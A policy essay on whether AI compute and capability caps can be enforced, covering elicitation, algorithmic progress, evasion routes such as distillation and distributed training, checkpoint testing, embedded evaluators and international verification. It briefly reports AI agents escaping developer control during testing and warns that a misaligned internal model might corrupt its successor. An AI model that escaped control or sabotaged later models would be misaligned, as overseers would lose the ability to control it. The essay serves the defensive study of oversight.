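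Proof of intent would also be harder to find. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests, and investigators could examine it. A developer that stops elicitation early leaves no such code. But AI is easier to police than diesel cars in one respect, because customers can tell that a model is good at programming, whereas drivers can't see nitrogen oxides.

### Making honesty pay

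Whistleblowers can greatly raise the chance of detection. Suppose 20 employees know that their company has hidden a result, and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰), which is above the 42% needed in the original example. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. SB 53 already protects whistleblowers, as Diario TI notes. But protection does little about convenient choices that nobody in the company regards as wrong. Employees will report a deleted test result more readily than a decision to spend one week on elicitation instead of eight.

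Regulators could remove some of these choices by setting the tests, the scoring rule and the minimum elicitation budget before anyone sees a result. They could also have outsiders run the final round of elicitation. A company that pays its testers and can replace them may still influence the result, so a regulator should assign the testers and pay them from a common fund. It could also pay them a bonus for any verified score above the developer's own, which would reward them for finding what the developer had missed. The testers would need full access to the model, perhaps through an embedded evaluator.

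Even a state can have difficulty getting test information from a developer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A regulator enforcing a cap should not have to depend on subpoenas after an accident. It could make access to test records a condition of approving a model.

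Legislators could also make developers liable for abilities that someone discovers later. If testing within the permitted elicitation budget showed that a model exceeded the cap, the developer would pay a penalty whether or not it had lied. The regulator would not have to prove intent, and developers would have a financial reason to test carefully. With a $1.2 billion penalty, for example, spending another $20 million on elicitation before release would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a later violation by more than about 1.7 percentage points.

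This could be unfair to a developer that tested well but whose model was shown to exceed the limit by a technique invented two years later. The law could set a time limit, or it could fine only developers that missed methods known at the time and require the others just to withdraw the model. It would also have to stop developers from obstructing outside research to hide violations. A much lower penalty for developers that report their own mistakes would give them a reason to keep testing after release.

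California's case against OpenAI seeks fines of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but IBTimes UK reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a regulator enforcing a cap could do the same, a developer that hid an ability would no longer keep what it had earned from it, even if it was caught late. A court would still have to decide how much of the company's profit came from the hidden ability, which is difficult when the same model also writes software and answers everyday questions.

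## Whether limits on compute keep their meaning over time

A developer under a compute cap doesn't have to understate anything to release a stronger model next year. Training methods improve, so the same number of operations buys more capability. Suppose that developers need only 1/*g* as much compute each year as the year before to reach a given level. A model that first took *R* times the permitted compute then fits under the cap after

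years = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

If the model first took 10²⁶ FLOP and the cap is 10²⁵, *R* is 10. The table gives the answer for four published values of *g*, both for this cap and for the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴. The last column shows 10²⁶ divided by *g*⁵, which is the highest cap that would keep the same capability out of reach for five years.

| Yearly gain *g* | Years until it fits under 10²⁵ | Years until it fits under 10²⁴ | Cap needed to last five years |
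|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 4 × 10²³ |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 10²⁰ |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |

At the higher rates, a cap meant to last five years would have to be set too low to enforce. Under the treaty's assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would exceed 10²⁰ FLOP in less than two hours.

### Why estimates of the rate differ

The value of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covered only pretraining, in models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, has a central estimate of 6. It first estimated how much capability extra compute adds when the method stays the same, by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. It then attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods.

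The result depends heavily on which model generation is used for comparison. Llama 2 gives a rate of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the researchers could not identify why. The full range runs from 1 to 50. On the central estimate, capability would still rise by 0.3 points a year if nobody increased training compute, while the leading models gained 0.55 points a year. Freezing compute would therefore have slowed progress by a little less than half.

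*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) reports the highest rates. For a series of scores on a general index, Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, tracked how quickly the least compute needed to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16× a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60×. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

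The method is noisy, with rates for individual scores ranging from 2 to 30,000 a year. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the December paper, objected that two unusually wasteful models accounted for the result. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew that objection. He still thinks the figures are too high, partly because newer models are better tuned to benchmarks, but he agrees that 3 is too low for this kind of progress.

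Scher measured *catch-up*, which is how fast developers reproduce a level of capability that somebody has already reached. Later developers know that the level is possible, and they can train on the stronger model's answers. Ho and his co-authors tried to leave out models trained on such answers. Catch-up is the right rate to use for a cap meant to stop an existing capability from spreading. It is probably too high for capabilities that no model has yet, because under a worldwide cap nobody would have a stronger model to copy.

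Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these and other estimates and gives a guess of a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At the rates in that interval, a fixed cap would loosen tenfold in seven months to a little over three years. The essay also shows how badly a single comparison can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million.

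### Whether a low cap would last longer

These calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this is not true of the most important methods. They trained small models of two designs, the LSTM and the transformer, which began to replace it in 2017. The LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

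From these results, they estimate that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 at about 10²² FLOP, but perhaps only 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The smaller figure is a factor of about 1.3 a year, and at that rate the compute allowed under a cap would become ten times as effective in roughly eight years. A low cap could also slow the discovery of new methods, since methods that help only in large runs look unremarkable in small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances have historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

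*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If a cap holds *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

The treaty's ceiling would get less of this protection than the argument implies. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it is about 80 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated the 3,360-fold saving, and methods that work best in large runs already work at 10²⁴ FLOP. Their evidence is also limited. It comes from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the 2024 study that produced the rate of 3 had found this kind of scale effect negligible.

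Researchers may also have found methods suited to large runs because they were working with more and more compute. Under a cap, they would look for methods suited to the permitted scale. Some of the gains may also come from better data rather than better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in small experiments that better training text accounted for more of the improvement since 2019 than better model design did. Nobody knows whether improvements in data depend on scale as much as improvements in algorithms do.

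### Capability that the count misses

Even if pretraining methods stopped improving, developers could get more from a fixed amount of training compute. An essay by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The extra training likely took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, so a regulator adding up all the training operations would have recorded an increase of at most 10%. Together with longer reasoning at the time of use, this training raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 48% to 77%.

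A limit on training also does not cover inference compute. In AISI's tests, a 50-million-token budget let models complete cyber tasks seven times as long. On a model with 100 billion active parameters, that budget uses about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. The benefit of more inference compute seems to be growing. According to *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, a newsletter article about an OpenAI chart, GPT-5.5's performance started to level off soon after 100,000 output tokens, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was still far from levelling off.

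Distillation can give a small model much of the capability produced by a large training run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's capability with 3% of the compute. At that ratio, a developer could copy most of the ability of a 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the treaty's ceiling. Current models may not compress as well. Distillation also doesn't extend the frontier, so under a worldwide cap it could give developers at most the capability of the best existing model. But dozens of models already exceed the treaty's ceiling, and many are free to download.

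Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, has a similar effect. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and a quarter as much for synthetic data would exceed a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP only if the regulator counted both. The EU counts both, but the Biden administration's order did not. Models now also filter training data and design practice tasks for other models, and it is unclear how much of that compute should count toward the total.

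A developer could also spread one run over many sites. Fifty 16-chip clusters, each small enough to go unregistered under the treaty, could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. If slow connections between the sites wasted three-quarters of the clusters' capacity, the run would take about two months. In April 2026, MIRI published a post on how to catch covert training of this kind during a pause.

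A cap on training would leave many chips free for these other uses. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, and the computing power assigned to them fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

### What defenders can do, and what it costs

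Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler say that officials should consider whether to change a compute threshold at least every couple of months, and that the law could also provide for automatic changes. But a lower threshold covers more start-ups and universities, which raises costs for them and for the regulator. At *g* = 6, a cap of 10²⁵ would have to fall to 1.3 × 10²¹ within five years, an amount that 16 H100s can perform in less than a day. If a schedule were based on a rate of 3 and the true rate was 10, developers could do 11 times as much with their permitted compute after two years as the regulator had intended. Lowering the cap also does not affect models that people trained legally the year before and have already copied.

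Heim and Koessler point out that society may get better at handling a given capability, so the compute threshold could fall more slowly or even rise. This is a good reason to be flexible if the aim is to limit risk, but it doesn't help a regulator who has promised to hold capability below a particular level.

A regulator could also count all compute, including that used for training the teacher model, generating synthetic data and running inference. This would close several loopholes, but a single total treats every operation alike, even though reasoning training can add far more capability per operation than further pretraining. Each kind of compute could be given a different weight, but nobody has measured the right weights, and the methods affect one another. Inference is harder still, because most of it takes place after the sale. Limiting it would mean metering customers' use and deciding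 how long a model may work on one task.

Scher and colleagues would restrict both training and research on making it more efficient. If the research restrictions worked, they would address the reason compute caps weaken over time, and Scher's later estimate of catch-up progress makes them look more urgent. But governments would have to police ideas and small experiments, and everyone would lose cheaper, more energy-efficient AI for harmless purposes. If the big advances require large training runs, the cap itself would prevent much of this research. If better data matters more, inspectors would have to watch many more small laboratories.

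The easiest response is to use compute only to decide which models to examine, which Epoch AI and Heim and Koessler both favour. An outdated threshold can still be a useful filter as long as it catches the strongest models, and Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future gains from post-training. But this approach gives up the compute cap, so a regulator who still wanted a ceiling would have to enforce it with capability tests.

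### Measuring how long a cap would hold

Researchers can already check two forecasts against what happened with little effort, as long as they use the 2025 version of the index. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would need only about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to match the index score of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Scher's forecast implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 20 a year, and Shah's implies a factor of 13.

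A more informative and direct experiment would be to rebuild the best public training recipes of 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, including post-training, and use each at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers would then test all the models with the same inference budget. Comparing years would show how fast the capability achievable under a fixed cap rises, and comparing sizes would show whether it rises more slowly under a low cap. Running each recipe with and without a stronger teacher model would separate catch-up from other progress. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about a month at 40% utilisation, so a government could afford the whole experiment.

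Those recipes come from years when researchers were free to use more compute. A sponsor could find out what researchers would achieve under a cap by holding a yearly contest in which every team gets 10²⁴ FLOP and may use any method. The best score each year would show how fast capability rises when talented people concentrate on the permitted scale.

The regulator could then compare that rate with the distance between the best model under the cap and the forbidden level. On the scale that Ho and his co-authors use, GPT-5 is 1.05 points above GPT-4, and progress at fixed compute could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year. At 0.1 points a year, a cap would hold for five years if the best permitted model started 0.5 points below the forbidden level, about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At 0.5 points a year, the model would have to start 2.5 points below, more than twice the gap between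 GPT-4 and GPT-5.

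## Whether a capability limit can be enforced before it is crossed

A regulator can measure a model's capability only once the model exists, and by then somebody can copy or use it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in under half an hour.

Companies also use models internally well before they sell them. The Indian Express reports that the systems speeding up Anthropic's research were unreleased and had finished training between July and October 2026. METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but it did not publish that judgment until 5 November, 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had trained two more models. If the threshold had been a cap, possibly illegal models could have spent those weeks helping to build their successors.

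### Forecasts from smaller models

At the earliest, a regulator could act before training starts, using a forecast of the model's abilities. To make the forecast, the developer trains several small models by the planned method, tests them, and extends the trend to the full-sized model. These forecasts are more accurate for prediction error than for any single ability.

Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. Three small models get each step right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, so they complete the attack in 0.0001%, 0.004% and 0.08% of attempts. A tester who runs 100 attempts on each will almost certainly see only failures. If the per-step rate keeps rising by 10 points, the fifth model in the series succeeds 12% of the time. A tester who had scored each step separately could have predicted this, but only if they knew the steps in advance. Scoring steps therefore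 can't forecast abilities nobody has thought of, such as those that appeared unpredicted at new levels of log-perplexity.

Well-informed people have also misjudged the general pace. Mowshowitz says METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR estimated the overall factor at 1.9, or about 1.7 without the most recent internal models, so a regulator who saw only public models would be forecasting from out-of-date information.

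### Tests during training

Inspectors could instead test the checkpoints that a developer saves during training. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that a misaligned model in internal use might try to corrupt its successor long before release.

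Under a cap, a training run might stop after each quarter of its planned compute and continue only if the latest checkpoint scored low enough. But a checkpoint from pretraining is still a base model, so testers would first have to give it a short version of post-training, and the test result would be only as good as that version.

Thorough tests also take time. METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5 took ten business days. Pausing training four times for that long would add eight weeks to a run that otherwise takes five. If training continued during the tests, each result would apply to an earlier version of the model. A reasonable compromise would be to run quick automatic tests throughout and pause for a full examination only when the scores come near the limit.

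Developers have begun to allow some of this access, but to look for misbehaviour rather than to enforce a cap. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. OpenAI has since agreed to let METR sample checkpoints from its largest reinforcement learning run.

### How far below the cap to stop

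Capability can keep rising between one test and the next, so developers would have to stop some distance below the cap:

margin = pace × (time between tests + time to act) + largest likely jump

If a general index rises 15 points a year and inspectors test every three months, a model that passes one test could gain 3.75 points before the next. The stopping point must therefore be about 4 points below the cap. The table adds less favorable assumptions one at a time. The 1.9 figure is METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the 5-point jump is invented.

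| Assumption | Margin, in points |
|---|---|
| 15 points a year, tests every three months | 3.75 |
| Inspectors also need a month to finish the test and act | 5 |
| Progress is 1.9 times as fast | 9.5 |
| One new method adds 5 points at once | 14.5 |

A margin of 14.5 points is most of the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and nearly a year of progress at the old pace. Testing every two weeks would reduce the margin to about 8.5 points. Testing more often than that would hardly help, because most of the remaining margin allows for a jump. Nobody can work out the largest future jump from past ones, and ARC Prize's description of Astra as a step change is a reason not to assume that jumps will be small.

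This margin allows only for the passage of time. A regulator would have to add a second margin, possibly much larger, for better elicitation.

A margin below the cap reduces the harm from misjudging a close call. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but had not yet doubled its pace. The report's private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded it. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. If two had been a cap with no margin, a great deal would have depended on a difference of 0.03. With a stopping point at 1.5, the company would have faced the same dispute earlier, when a wrong answer would have done less harm.

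### After a breach

If a model crosses the cap anyway, an enforcer has several options, none of which fully restores the earlier situation. It can halt the training run, but the saved checkpoints remain. It can forbid the company to use the model internally, but then someone has to monitor what the company's chips are running. It can order the company to delete the model's parameters, but nobody can prove that no copy survives.

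Deletion also leaves behind whatever the model has already produced. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. To remove a forbidden model's influence as well, a regulator would have to trace the code and training data the model wrote, and any research ideas that staff took from it. Keeping one sealed copy may be wiser than deleting every copy, because inspectors could use it to find out how the breach happened and what the model can do.

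Fast enforcement matters more than the size of the penalty, because a fine may deter the next company but does not stop a model that is already running.

Few authorities hold powers of this kind in late 2026. The European Commission comes closest. It can have a model on the market restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but it is unclear how far this power extends to a model that a company only uses internally. The Commission also has to learn of the danger before it can act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident involving the software distribution service RubyGems in May 2026. It attributes such gaps partly to legal uncertainty about what providers must report.

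None of the American state laws described earlier lets an agency order a developer to stop training. California has asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI, but to get one it must win a lawsuit after the harm has occurred.

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would let a federal agency keep a dangerous model off the market. *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches' critical account of the company's campaign, describes a much narrower draft bill that the company had been showing to Congress. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model that exceeded a capability limit without posing such a risk could have stayed in use.

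### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

American developers have so far accepted only voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. President Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. The accord gives no official the power to stop a training run, so a company that broke its pledge would mainly damage its reputation.

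Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators with that access would be well placed to enforce a cap early, because they could see internal models and checkpoints before release.

Anthropic went further in practice than OpenAI. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question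 in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

Excluding architecture would matter for caps on training compute, because an evaluator who can't learn how many parameters a model uses can't do the simplest count of that compute. The evaluator could still test the model's abilities or its log-perplexity.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because each assessor gets only what OpenAI thinks that assessor's project needs. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask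 for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Publication was the hardest point in the negotiations. Reuters reported, in an article carried by the Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports.

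Other complaints are about the evaluators' independence and number. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and says that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

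Staff may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

These arrangements give evaluators useful rights to inspect and publish, but no power to enforce a limit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. Under a legal cap, an evaluator who found a breach could report it to an authority with the power to stop the run, and would need permission to do so immediately, before any argument about redactions.

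### A waiting period between generations

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that developers wait before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the period. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next.

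Anthropic's recent internal models finished training roughly 45 days apart. If each generation depended entirely on help from the one before, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 59 days and cut the pace by about a quarter. A 90-day wait would cut it by two-thirds. The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models would keep working during the wait.

An inspector enforcing this rule would need the date training ended and a record of what the model did afterwards, but would not need to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Someone would still have to measure whether the model advances the frontier, because the rule applies only to models that do. Congress could avoid that measurement by covering every new model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

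The rule would give testers time, but it does not cap capability at any level. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which fits into 90 days but not into 60 or 14.

The main objection is that outsiders can't tell whether a company has waited. Anthropic also announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when training begins. The author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because its stock-market prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there carries legal risk. No similar statement supports the 14-day rule. Amodei thinks an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but according to Tech Trenches he does not say that anyone will check the log.

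This problem looks easier than proving that a model lacks an ability. A developer could file a digital fingerprint of the model on the day training ends, and an embedded evaluator could compare it with records of the jobs the company's chips ran. The law would also have to cover unfinished models. Otherwise a developer could use a checkpoint for research and keep the waiting period from ever starting by saying that training was still under way.

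Critics also object to the rule itself. Freedom Bunker quotes start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam as saying that Amodei does not explain who would control the regulator and that established companies would end up writing the rules. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Making only American companies wait raises the same worry. Amodei puts their lead over Chinese developers at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If each 90-day wait shortened that lead by 90 days, two to four waits would eliminate it.

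### Inspection between rival states

Governments could avoid that loss if they all accepted the same limit, but each would want proof that the others were complying. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, explains why giving that proof can be dangerous. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspections were also opportunities for spying. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection.

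The article draws on research by Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe into why arms control is rare. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so a rival can count them from outside. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who goes inside to check will also see commercial secrets. Outsiders can find a data centre too, but like a fermenter it has several possible uses. Its chips may be serving customers, training a model or running military software.

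To check that a training run stayed below a compute limit, inspectors might ask how many chips were used, how they were connected, how heavily they were used, and how much network traffic there was. They would also learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Even summary reports could reveal a laboratory's schedule if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. Better AI would let the rival learn more from the same data, even years after storing it.

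The article proposes *filterability*, which means that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what information leaves its facility. A chip might certify only that a training run had stayed under the limit. It is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state. The article's example is also an easier case than a cap, since the two countries would only warn each other of large training runs and could keep developing AI.

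Verifying a capability cap would expose much more secret information than verifying a compute cap. Inspectors would need to use the model, fine-tune it and try the best harnesses, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The inspecting state would also have to reveal some of its own knowledge, because a good test of cyberattack ability shows what its designers know about attacking computers. Each side could hold back its best methods, but the test would then miss capabilities that those methods could bring out. A limit on compute is therefore easier for rival governments to accept than a limit on what a model can do.
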